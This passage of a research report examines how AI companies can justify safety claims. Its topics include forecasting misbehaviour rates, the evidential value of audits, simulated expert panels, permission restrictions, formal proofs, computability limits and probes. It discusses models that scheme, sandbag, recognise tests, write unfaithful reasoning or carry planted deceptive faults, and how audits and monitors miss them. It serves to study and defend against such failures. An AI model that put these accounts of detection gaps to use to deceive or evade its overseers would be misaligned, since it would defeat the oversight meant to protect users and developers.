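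A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate well with the outcome. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their method with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The replays were closer to the actual rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall. They did better in the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, and were closer in 8 of them. A company most needs to know about these categories, but it can't tell in advance which they will be.

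The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, not to changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

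The two counts can also agree and both be wrong. If the graders miss a subtle kind of deception, they will miss it both before and after the release, and the forecast will look accurate. The graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, so they could become less reliable if later models reason less openly.

The coding agent's company could check similar forecasts, but it may struggle to do so for the harm it cares about most. If its agent deletes production data in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, the company may wait years to see enough deletions to check a forecast. It could instead forecast a more common mistake, such as changing a table without first making a backup. If it predicts this mistake in 1 in 200 sessions and observes it in 1 in 20, it has good reason to distrust its tests for deletions too. If the forecast is accurate, the company still has to assume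 that its tests predict deletions as well as they predict missing backups.

### How much a pass is worth

Planted faults provide the numbers needed to calculate how much a passed test should change a reviewer's mind. The likelihood ratio of a pass is

P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

and a pass multiplies the odds of safety by this ratio. Suppose that 95% of safe models and 40% of unsafe planted models pass an audit. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. A reviewer who was 90% sure that the model was safe had odds of 9 to 1. After a pass the odds are about 21 to 1, or 95.5%.

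The AuditBench results illustrate the possible range. The table is based on the assumptions that each success rate is the share of unsafe models that an audit catches and that every safe model passes.

| Share of unsafe models caught | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of safety after a pass, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5% (chat only) | 1.6 | 93.3% |
| 58.0% (best tool, all models) | 2.4 | 95.5% |
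| 86.6% (best tool, easiest models) | 7.5 | 98.5% |

Even if testers can make most unsafe models misbehave, a failed attempt is strong evidence of safety only if they rarely succeed with safe models. Kaur considers testers who succeed with 90% of unsafe models. If they also succeed with 10% of safe models, one failed attempt multiplies the odds of safety by 9. If they succeed with 85% of safe models, even five independent failures multiply the odds by only 7.6. If they succeed with 90% of both, a failed attempt isn't evidence either way. Companies that publish only how often their testers made a model misbehave therefore don't give readers enough information to interpret a failed attempt.

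When harms are rare, a test with no failures can be weaker evidence than a test with one. According to Kaur, 520 harmless replies multiply the odds that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 by about 1.3. A single harmful reply among the 520 would instead multiply the odds of the higher rate by about 1.5.

Confirmation theory studies how strongly evidence supports a claim, which is different from how probable the claim is. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe two measures that Bloomfield and Rushby use for a claim C and evidence E:

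Keynes = log[P(C | E) / P(C)]

Eells = P(C | E) − P(C)

If the reviewer starts at 90%, the audit above raises the probability of safety to 95.5%, and the Eells measure is 0.055. If the reviewer starts at 50%, the same audit raises it to about 70%, and the measure is 0.20. The claim is more probable in the first case, but the reviewer already had most of that confidence before the audit. The initial 90% may come from an unexamined bridge assumption, such as the belief that a new model behaves like the last.

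Both measures depend on how probable the reviewer thought C was before seeing E. The measure that runs from −1 to 1 compares P(E | C) with P(E | not C), so it doesn't depend on that initial probability. It is about 0.41 for this audit in both cases, compared with 0.13 for the coding agent's 3,000 sessions. Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how high any of these measures should be before a company relies on the evidence.

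A second piece of evidence is most valuable when it differs from the first. If E₁ is already known, adding E₂ multiplies the probability of C by

P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

If the company repeats the same audit, unsafe models that passed once will probably pass again. The second pass (E₂) is then almost certain whether or not the model is safe, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Two audits with the same pass rates that miss unrelated faults would together multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 5.6, raising the probability from 90% to 98%.

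### Asking a panel of language models

Many doubts in a safety case can't be tested by planting examples or waiting for a track record. For doubts like these, engineers in other fields often use the Delphi method, in which each expert gives an estimate, reads an anonymous summary of the others' estimates and reasons, and then revises. This takes months and is expensive, so Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models in their 2025 study.

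Their panel had 50 members, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. They tested it on 100 events from the forecasting site Metaculus that had been resolved after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's users, meaning that events it gave a 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. But the panel also avoided extreme probabilities, and a forecaster who gives every event the average rate can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

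Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters, or objections, was correct. The objections were to the argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that a model is unable to increase the risk of cyberattack. The panel gave a probability of 19% to the objection that a model might scheme and evade fine-tuning, and 73% to the objection that attackers' own data would undermine the evaluation. It gave the other six between 62% and 71%. If the eight objections were independent, the chance that none of them is correct would be less than 1 in 3,000. The researchers expect a developer to resolve most of the objections before deployment, so the figures mainly show what work remains, rather than how sound a finished case would be.

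Ten repetitions of the procedure gave estimates that varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows the method is repeatable, but 50 copies of one model probably share the same blind spots, and they would agree just as closely if they were all wrong.

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part of the argument. One fragment claims that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has seven components, including four warrants. One warrant states that a rehearsal of the emergency shutdown represents real conditions, although executives under commercial pressure might not follow the procedure. If the components are independent and all necessary, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the fragment, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt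 that anyone could be this confident in claims about future events. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) have since proposed a method that accounts for how much subclaims depend on each other.

Later panels have done well on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, asked panels to predict how AI agents would score on three cybersecurity benchmarks. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the experts, the predictions had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.98 with the real scores. But the ranges that panel members considered plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, so a company that used the ends of those ranges as worst cases would often be wrong.

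Researchers have compared panels of simulated experts with human experts on quantities that nobody can measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts disagreed less among themselves than the humans did, and they sometimes estimated a lower risk when the attacker had a more capable tool. Lorenz and Fritz found that human and simulated panels differed most on the questions where every panel was least certain. Panels are likely to be just as uncertain about a bridge assumption that concerns a future catastrophe, so a simulated panel's record on benchmarks gives little reason to trust its judgment of that assumption.

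### When an earlier test stops counting

A test of a bridge assumption applies to a particular system and setting, so some changes to either should invalidate the result. The table shows what the coding agent's company might do.

| Change | Why the earlier test may no longer apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The company measured its audit's pass rates on the old one | Plant the same faults in the new model and make a new forecast |
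| New tool or permission | Old sessions contain no use of it | Void the forecast for any harm that the tool makes possible |
| Higher ability | The agent may recognise audits or hide faults that its predecessor couldn't | Void the audit's pass rates and plant harder faults |
| New kinds of customer | The mix of tasks may differ | Reweight or repeat the forecast with recent sessions |
| New grader | The company no longer counts predicted and observed faults in the same way | Grade a sample of old sessions again |

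OpenAI's data give some support to the distinction between voiding a test and updating it. Changes in what users asked caused fairly small errors from one GPT-5 model to the next, so a company can probably use recent conversations to correct for ordinary shifts. But Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. If users could not ask the old agent to manage backups, replaying its sessions will not show how the new agent manages them.

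Test results can also go out of date when the model stays the same. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI updating the models' instructions. An expiry date is therefore useful even if the company never replaces its model.

A clean record is weaker evidence about the future than it seems, even if nothing changes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. Aircraft makers can claim far more because they also know how they designed and built the aircraft.

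### Does every test need another bridge?

All these tests rely on further bridge assumptions. A company that plants faults assumes that its audit detects natural faults about as well as planted ones, and a company that checks its forecasts assumes that the next deployment will resemble the last. Either company could test its assumption, but that test would rely on other assumptions.

Researchers who plant faults in models acknowledge that their results may not apply to natural faults. Anthropic found that a simple classifier of internal activations could almost perfectly detect when a model trained to be deceptive was about to misbehave, but left open whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive naturally. Taylor and colleagues think the models they trained to underperform could be either harder or easier to detect than natural sandbaggers. A model trained directly to underperform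 doesn't have to reason about doing so, so its reasoning won't reveal it. But a model that underperforms for its own reasons might resist the training that restored the planted models' abilities.

This doubt limits how much evidence any number of planted faults can provide. If a share u of naturally unsafe models would pass the audit no matter how well it detects planted faults, the likelihood ratio of a pass is at most 1/u. When u is 20%, the ratio can't exceed 5, so a reviewer who starts out 90% confident that a model is safe can't be more than 97.8% confident after it passes.

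Even so, the further bridge assumption is often weaker than the original one. A company needs to assume very little to discover that an audit is bad. An audit that misses a saboteur who doesn't hide is very unlikely to catch one who does, and the copy of the coding agent that deletes tables on full disks exposes a gap in the tests whether or not training would ever produce such an agent. A company needs a much stronger assumption to conclude from planted faults that an audit is good. It can make that assumption more plausible by planting faults in several unrelated ways and checking that the audit catches them at similar rates, though in AuditBench the rates were very different.

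The further bridge assumption behind a forecast can also be easier to check than the original one. The original might be that invented test tasks resemble customers' work. With replays, the company assumes instead that next month's sessions will resemble last month's, and it can compare the two every month. The forecast only has to be accurate enough for the decision. If the coding agent's company claims a deletion rate of 1 in 100 and the forecast predicts 1 in 1,000, a forecast that could be wrong by a factor of five may be good enough.

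The further bridge is no easier to check when the harm is very rare or the model hides it. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once per 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how to extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment, but assumes that the requests in both come from the same distribution. A model that waits for a real opportunity to do damage would violate that assumption. It would also do no damage in earlier deployments that lacked such an opportunity, so the company's forecasts would look accurate until the first failure.

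## Can safety be certified directly instead?

A company can certify safety directly if the harm is narrow enough to describe exactly. It can take away an agent's means of doing the harm, or prove that the software around the agent never lets the harm happen. Both methods replace premises about how the agent behaves outside its tests with premises that are often easier to check, such as ones about the permission system or the accuracy of a mathematical model.

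### Taking away the means

Suppose the company gives the coding agent an account that can read production tables but can't delete them. The full-disk agent would still try to delete old tables when a disk filled up, but the database would reject the command. The company no longer needs to know whether the agent is careful or whether it recognises tests.

Engineers still need to check the permission system, but it is much easier to test than the agent. An engineer can log in to the agent's account and try every kind of deletion, and the database will respond the same way in a test as in real use. The list of permissions is also short enough to read in full.

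However, the restriction covers only deletions through that account. The agent might find an administrator's password in a configuration file, or write an update script that the company's release software later runs with full permissions. To conclude that the agent can't delete production data at all, the company has to assume it has closed every such path. That is still a bridge assumption, but it concerns systems the company built and can inspect.

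Restrictions also make an agent less useful, and an agent that maintains databases has to be able to change them. As a compromise, the company could let it "delete" tables by moving them to a store that keeps them for 30 days. The safety of the data then depends on the store working and on somebody noticing a mistake within 30 days.

### Proving that a restriction works

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used proof instead of testing to check a restriction. They worked on PocketFlow, a small agentic framework (software that turns a language model's outputs into actions). They compare their method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity if active control fails, whatever the cause.

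The proof is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It represents the AI model as a procedure with no content, which may return any action that the framework accepts. The proof has two parts:

- An abstract description of the framework obeys the safety policy for every possible sequence of actions.
- Every step that the real framework can take matches a step in the abstract description, with the same action.

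Together these imply that the real framework obeys the policy at every step, even if the model is scheming, because the proof covers every action the model could choose.

Moon and Varshney had language models write the specification and the proofs, which Dafny checked. Because a specification can be so weak that any program satisfies it, they restricted what the models could see while deriving the safety properties, and rejected specifications that didn't distinguish good behaviour from bad.

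The main remaining premise, called effect exclusivity, is that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the checked interface. A flaw in the operating system could make this false, and the paper mentions one in Linux that existed for nearly ten years before anyone disclosed it. The paper therefore recommends running the framework inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if something gets around the interface. The company must also trust Dafny, the policy itself, and a small piece of code that connects the framework to the model.

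The policy can cover only actions, so it can forbid a payment or a database change but not a lie. It also works best when each permitted action is narrow. If one of them is "run this Python program", the framework would have to predict what the program will do. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) points out that a list of approved tools gives little protection if it includes an interpreter, because the interpreter can receive a dangerous program as data. The company would do better to limit which files and servers any program can reach.

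*Containment Verification*, a workshop paper, shows that a developer can prove a useful safety property of an agent's software without understanding the agent. But the paper is about a deliberately minimal framework, and commercial frameworks are larger and change often.

### What a proof needs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement. It needs a model of the system and its surroundings, a specification of what must or must not happen, and a checker that confirms each step of the proof.

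Suppose the company wants to prove that the coding agent never fills a disk. It adds a gate that refuses all writing when less than 5 GB is free, and limits each command to writing 1 GB. Let f be the free space in GB. The specification is that f is always at least 4, and the proof considers one command at a time:

- If f is at least 5 before the command, the agent writes at most 1 GB, so f is at least 4 afterwards.
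- If f is between 4 and 5, the gate refuses to write, so f doesn't change.

So if f starts at 4 or more, it never falls below 4, however many commands the agent runs. No number of tests could establish this for an unlimited number of commands.

But the model in this proof includes only the agent's own commands. If a customer's email server writes to the same disk, the disk can still fill up. The proof is valid, but its model doesn't match the customer's computer. Somebody has to judge whether the model fits the real system, and that judgment is the bridge between the proof and the system.

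The specification can also fail to forbid some harmful actions. If it forbids only deleting database tables, the agent can still empty every table. If it forbids emptying them too, the agent can still overwrite every customer's address with the same address. People can add more rules, but the proof establishes only that the agent follows the rules they wrote down.

A company can sometimes allow for errors in the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models of their surroundings whose error researchers can measure. Suppose that at each step the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most e in total variation distance. Over n steps, the probability of harm can then differ from the proven one by at most

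n × e

If a session has 1,000 steps and the proof gives a risk of zero, the company needs e to be at most 1 in 100 million to meet its limit of 1 in 100,000 sessions. Its 3,000 test sessions would contain 3 million steps, which could at best establish an error of about 1 in a million. The test sessions would also measure the error only in situations like those they cover.

The checker is the least worrying of the three. It can be a small program that experts examine closely. A company can even let an AI system it doesn't trust search for a proof, because the checker will reject a wrong one. The company can't delegate the specification as easily, because no comparable check can detect that a specification leaves out a harm.

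### What happened to Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an ambitious use of these methods in *Towards guaranteed safe AI*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which cites their paper, describes the aim as AI systems guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it with a guaranteed probability. One method is to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a checker can verify. This won't work for everything a network has learned, just as a physicist can program a method for steering a rocket but not their own method of recognising their mother. Another method requires verifiable models of how AI systems affect the world, and the consensus describes these models as still hard to construct.

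The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, began a programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. The programme's aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

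The programme has since cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for this purpose and moved the money to tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has also become less likely.

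The first applications are in cybersecurity. On 4 September 2026 the £59 million programme opened a call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asks applicants to state the threats and assumptions that their proofs cover, and a separate team will attack each finished system. The approach has a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, where verified software that included the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a helicopter that carries a crew.

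The programme runs until the end of 2027 and currently focuses on using AI to verify software and other engineered systems, which is easier than verifying a powerful AI. Verifying a firewall doesn't show that the agent behind it is safe, but it can support a design restriction that depends on the firewall to enforce it. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists formal verification and world models with formal guarantees as subjects for research.

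### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a customer's password. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program p, we can write a new program that runs p and then deletes a table. The new program reaches the deletion only if p stops, so it is safe exactly when p runs forever. A perfect safety checker would therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such checker can exist.

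*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. The program takes a forbidden action only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture states that no such number exists. Mathematicians have never proved or disproved the conjecture, so nobody knows whether the program is safe.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but not a proof that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to prove safe. The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "don't know". *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that must stay safe forever, and explicitly leaves out checkers that abstain and restricted classes of systems.

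The theorem also does not cover facts about how a system is built or configured, as opposed to what it computes. An engineer can read a list of permissions to check whether the coding agent's account can delete tables. Design restrictions are useful partly because they replace a question that may have no general method of solution with one whose answer an engineer can look up.

Several 2026 preprints extend these limits. They appear not to have been peer reviewed, so their conclusions deserve some caution, but their central arguments are short enough to check.

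Pérez-Acle shows that a checker can confirm every violation of a "never do X" rule by running the program until it does X. But no checker can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For a rule such as "always answer eventually", a checker can't confirm every violation either, because a program that hasn't answered yet may just be slow.

A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem. A sound rulebook of n bits, meaning one that never approves an unsafe program, always misses a safe program of about n bits. If the company writes a megabyte of rules, those rules will fail to approve some safe program of roughly a megabyte.

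A time limit makes every such rule decidable, but for some programs, a checker that is always right must then take nearly as long as running them would. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstacle comes from specially constructed programs and is rare among typical ones. Pérez-Acle also says that a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program, as long as it has a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The company could refuse any program it can't verify and ask the agent to write a simpler one.

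### Certification methods that miss safe agents

Franco and Gershenson prove a similar result about agents. They define a certification method as a procedure that approves some agents, never approves an unsafe one, and may run forever on the rest. They show that every such method fails to approve at least one safe agent, and they describe how to build that agent.

The agent contains a copy of the certification method and a copy of its own description. At each turn, it runs the method on itself for a little longer than before. The agent does something dangerous if the method has approved it by then, and something harmless otherwise.

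If the method ever approved this agent, the agent would later become dangerous. By definition, the method never approves an unsafe agent, so it never approves this one. The agent therefore does only harmless things forever, which makes it safe, but the method can't certify it.

For anyone who accepts that the method never makes mistakes, this argument proves that the agent is safe. The company could then add the agent to the method's approved list. The extended method would miss a different safe agent, and so on, so every method misses some safe agent, though no particular one has to be missed by them all.

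The preprint's title, which states that agent safety cannot be verified, is therefore too strong. Franco and Gershenson themselves accept that someone could in principle prove a single agent safe. The company needs a certificate only for its own agent, and can design that agent to be easier to certify.

Real computers have limited memory and time, so if danger has a checkable definition, the question can always be answered, but this may take too long. Suppose an agent remembers its last 10 results, each a whole number from 0 to 999. A tester who can only observe what the agent does in each situation may have to examine about 10³⁰ situations. Reading the agent's code doesn't always help. Franco and Gershenson show that the problem can be PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists know no fast general method for such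 problems. This is again a result about the worst cases, and a developer can avoid many of them by keeping the agent's design simple.

### Systems that change themselves

A safety certificate covers the version of a system that somebody examined. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether a certificate can also cover later versions if the system rewrites its own code.

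Let Φ be the rule that turns each version x into the next version, Φ(x). Theorem 7 states that, under certain conditions on Φ and the safety property, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. This is a correct application of Rice's theorem.

Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that even given that x is safe, no algorithm can decide whether Φ(x) will be safe. This doesn't follow. In the preprint's own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update makes it answer at most one input. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is always right. In this example, no algorithm can decide whether the present version is safe.

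The stronger conclusion is true for some other update rules. Suppose safety depends only on the first task in a program's list, and each update removes that task and moves the second one up. Knowing that the first task is safe provides no information about the second, and no algorithm can judge the second task's safety for every program.

A developer can't assume that a certificate survives an update, but may still be able to prove that a particular update is safe before installing it. A system that refused any change without such a proof would reject some safe improvements and probably change more slowly. Gumbau Mezquita regards this as giving up the system's generality, but a company that sells a database agent might accept that loss.

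### How many examples does it take to certify a network?

A company might hope to certify a neural network by checking it on a well-chosen set of examples with correct answers. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows how large that set may have to be to rule out every network in a given class except those that are right on all inputs.

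In their proof, they choose t of the input bits and put all inputs with the same values for those bits into one block, which gives 2ᵗ blocks. For each block, they construct a network called a deceiver that gives a wrong answer somewhere in that block and the right answer everywhere else. No two deceivers fail on the same input, so each example can rule out at most one of them. Certification therefore takes at least 2ᵗ examples, which is about a billion when t is 30.

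The deceivers need to be only slightly larger than the correct network. For one kind of circuit, one extra gate is enough. For a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind language models, it takes one extra attention head (a part that relates different positions in the input) and six extra numbers at each position.

This is a stronger version of the problem with π₀ and π₁, because there is a separate bad network for each of a huge number of blocks. But the result applies only when the evidence consists of inputs and outputs. Someone who can read the network's parameters may be able to rule out the deceivers without any examples. The result also doesn't show that training produces deceivers.

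Certification needs far fewer examples if a small share of wrong answers is acceptable, because the number required then grows only moderately with the size of the input. But a network with 31 input bits that is wrong on 1% of inputs is wrong on about 21 million of them, and some of those could be common in use.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained real transformers to recognise correct sums of two binary numbers, with 150 networks each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers. Every network made no errors in training or validation, each of which used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. On held-out test pairs, 1 of the 8-bit networks made mistakes, as did 10 of the 10-bit networks and 44 of the 12-bit networks.

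The ten faulty 10-bit networks all made their mistakes on different inputs. Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed all ten, but random sampling would have required about 3 million examples, nearly the whole test set, for a 95% chance of catching every one.

Ordinary training produced hidden exceptions in about 12% of these networks without anyone planting them, which is some evidence against the objection that it has no reason to do so. But the typical faulty 10-bit network was wrong on only about 5 of 3.1 million test cases, well below the coding agent's limit of 1 in 100,000. The networks were also small, and the task has exact answers, so the experiment provides little information about how often a large agent would learn a dangerous exception.

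### Evidence from inside the model

Liu's third kind of bridge is trusted evidence that doesn't come from behaviour. Two agents with the same test transcripts but different behaviour elsewhere must differ internally, so someone who inspects their internals may be able to tell them apart. The three main sources of such evidence are probes, interpretability and the model's written reasoning. A company that relies on any of them has to assume that the evidence reflects the computation that drives the model's behaviour.

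A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect activations from cases with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and choose weights w and a constant b so that the score

w · a + b

is high for one label and low for the other, where a is the list of activations. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contain information that goes with the label. That information may come from something else, such as writing style, which was a possible problem with Heidari and colleagues' measure of test awareness. The model may also not use the information when it decides what to do.

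The best results so far come from faults that researchers planted deliberately, as with Anthropic's classifier for models trained to deceive. These results may not carry over to deception that arises naturally.

Even an accurate probe can be hard to use on rare events. Suppose the coding agent is about to delete production data in 1 of every 100,000 sessions. A probe detects 99% of these cases but raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary sessions. In 100,000 sessions, the probe will raise about 1,000 alarms, and about one of them will be real. The company could pause the agent for review after each alarm, but a reviewer who has seen hundreds of false alarms may dismiss the real one.

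Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal parts do. Their best evidence comes from interventions, in which they change one part and observe the effect on behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed some features associated with fake content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in tests. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it indicates that the features affect what the model does. But an intervention can have side effects, and it doesn't show that researchers have found every part that matters. If researchers identify one mechanism that makes the agent careful with tables, the company still has to assume that no other mechanism overrides it.

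Written reasoning is the easiest of the three to read. If the coding agent writes that it plans to delete a table and hide the logs, the company has a strong reason to stop it. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of safety, because models don't write down everything that influences them. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, the activations distinguished tests from conversations, but the models rarely mentioned the difference. Moon and Varshney cite two 2023 studies that found models' written reasoning unfaithful, and argue that no current method does much to ensure the text matches the computation. The text is probably more reliable when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps.

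Probes and written reasoning, like behavioural tests, show only what the model computes on the inputs it is given. In Back de Luca and Fountoulakis' circuits, the extra gate that causes the wrong answers outputs zero on every input outside its block, so a probe trained on ordinary inputs would find nothing unusual. Anyone reading the circuit's design would notice the gate immediately, because the whole circuit for recognising sums has only three gates, but nobody can yet read a large language model that completely.

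## How do the routes to a safety claim rank?

The best route depends on the safety claim. If a company can describe one harm exactly, a design restriction is usually the best way to rule it out. But a restriction does little to support the claim that an agent will cause no severe harm of any kind, and a company making that claim has to rely on more doubtful bridge assumptions.

### Six criteria

Six criteria are useful for comparing routes:

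- Coverage: how much of the wanted property does the evidence check directly?
- Unverified steps: how many premises does a reviewer have to accept without a check?
- Testability: can anyone test the bridge assumption before deployment?
- Durability: does the bridge assumption stay plausible as systems become more capable?
- Visibility: if the argument fails, will somebody notice in time?
- Cost: how much money, time and usefulness does the developer give up?

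Doubt accumulates quickly over several unverified steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists eight assumptions behind ordinary testing that may not hold for AI agents, including that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process and that a human operator can effectively control the system. If the eight assumptions are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 66%. The likelihood of each step matters as well as the number of steps. Eight independent premises at 99% each have about a 92% chance of all being true, which is higher than a single premise at 80%.

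Visibility matters because a developer can respond to a failed attempt at harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, consider a developer that shuts its systems down as soon as it catches one such attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the developer catches it with probability c, the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is

s / (s + c)

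If s is 1% and c is 20%, this is about 5%. If c is 1%, it is 50%. The formula treats attempts as independent, but Clymer and colleagues warn that a system might learn from attempts nobody caught. Developers also have to keep monitoring a system they haven't changed. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent can behave unsafely even when its model, tools and credentials stay the same.

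A sound safety argument can be useless in practice if it requires developers to give up too much. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the common term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe. Its extreme example is building only AI systems as capable as those of 2010. These systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but many developers would refuse to accept that limit.

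### A published grading from 2024

Clymer and colleagues graded 16 examples of safety arguments on three scales:

- Practicality is strong if an AI company could use the argument within about a year, without fundamental research.
- Maximum strength is strong if the argument could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level by itself, and moderate if it would need the support of other arguments.
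- Scalability is moderate if the argument works for systems that can automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in a large economy. It is strong if the argument works even for systems whose output people can't reliably evaluate.

These are the summary grades for the arguments most closely related to the routes compared here:

| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
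|---|---|---|---|
| The system fails tests of dangerous abilities | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| The system lacks abilities that scheming requires | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| The system is isolated from the outside world | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| A proof shows that the model has a safety property | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Interpretability would reveal dangerous plans | Weak | Strong | Strong |
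| Written reasoning would reveal dangerous plans | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Developers can predict the behaviour of specially trained test models | Strong | Moderate | Strong |

None of the 16 arguments does well on all three criteria. Inability arguments scale badly because a system that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. It would also need to know a good deal about itself. For example, to realise that it must hire somebody to run an errand, it would have to know that it is an AI system. Isolation arguments scale badly because most work requires contact with the outside world.

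A correct proof is excellent evidence and doesn't obviously get weaker as systems improve, but in 2024 researchers could prove things about neural networks only in simple settings. Clymer and colleagues also knew of no formal property that would be enough to show a model is trustworthy.

A grade for maximum strength describes the best version of an argument, and a particular safety case may be much weaker. An inability argument is strong for GPT-2, an early language model that was far from capable of causing a catastrophe. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* makes the same general type of argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its outside reviewers found only weak support for its claims about deployment.

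Later evidence supports some of the grades better than others. The low scalability grade for inability arguments looks right, since Google has already set rules for models that these arguments no longer cover. Clymer and colleagues weren't sure whether AI systems could tell simulated situations from real ones, but current models can identify most simulated audits when asked.

The grades for written reasoning now look too high, because Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that models can recognise a test without writing about it. Clymer and colleagues had thought that models might struggle to tell traps from real opportunities without writing out their steps.

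Researchers have also built the test models that Clymer and colleagues proposed, planting faults in them for auditing games. This confirms that the method is practical, but auditors did badly when the faults were well hidden. Proof has become more practical for the software around a model, but hardly at all for the model itself.

### Grading the evidence by the claim

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, grade evidence by the claim it has to support. They consider behavioural evidence enough to show that a model has some ability, or to set limits on its bias or lack of robustness. They think developers also need evidence from inside the model to show that it has no hidden objective or that it doesn't deceive people.

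This position paper argues that interpretability is needed but doesn't claim that it is sufficient. Seth and Sankarapu say that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap. They also point out that independent auditors usually don't have access to a model's activations. Researchers in a study they cite needed that access to build probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

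Liu doesn't rank the routes. Liu's three kinds of bridge (wider test coverage, structural restrictions and trusted non-behavioural evidence) supplement behavioural tests rather than replace them. Liu also allows for other bridge assumptions, and arguments from inability or honesty would fit in that category.

### Comparing the six routes

The table below applies the six criteria to the main routes. The grading is this report's own synthesis, and others could reasonably fill in some cells differently.

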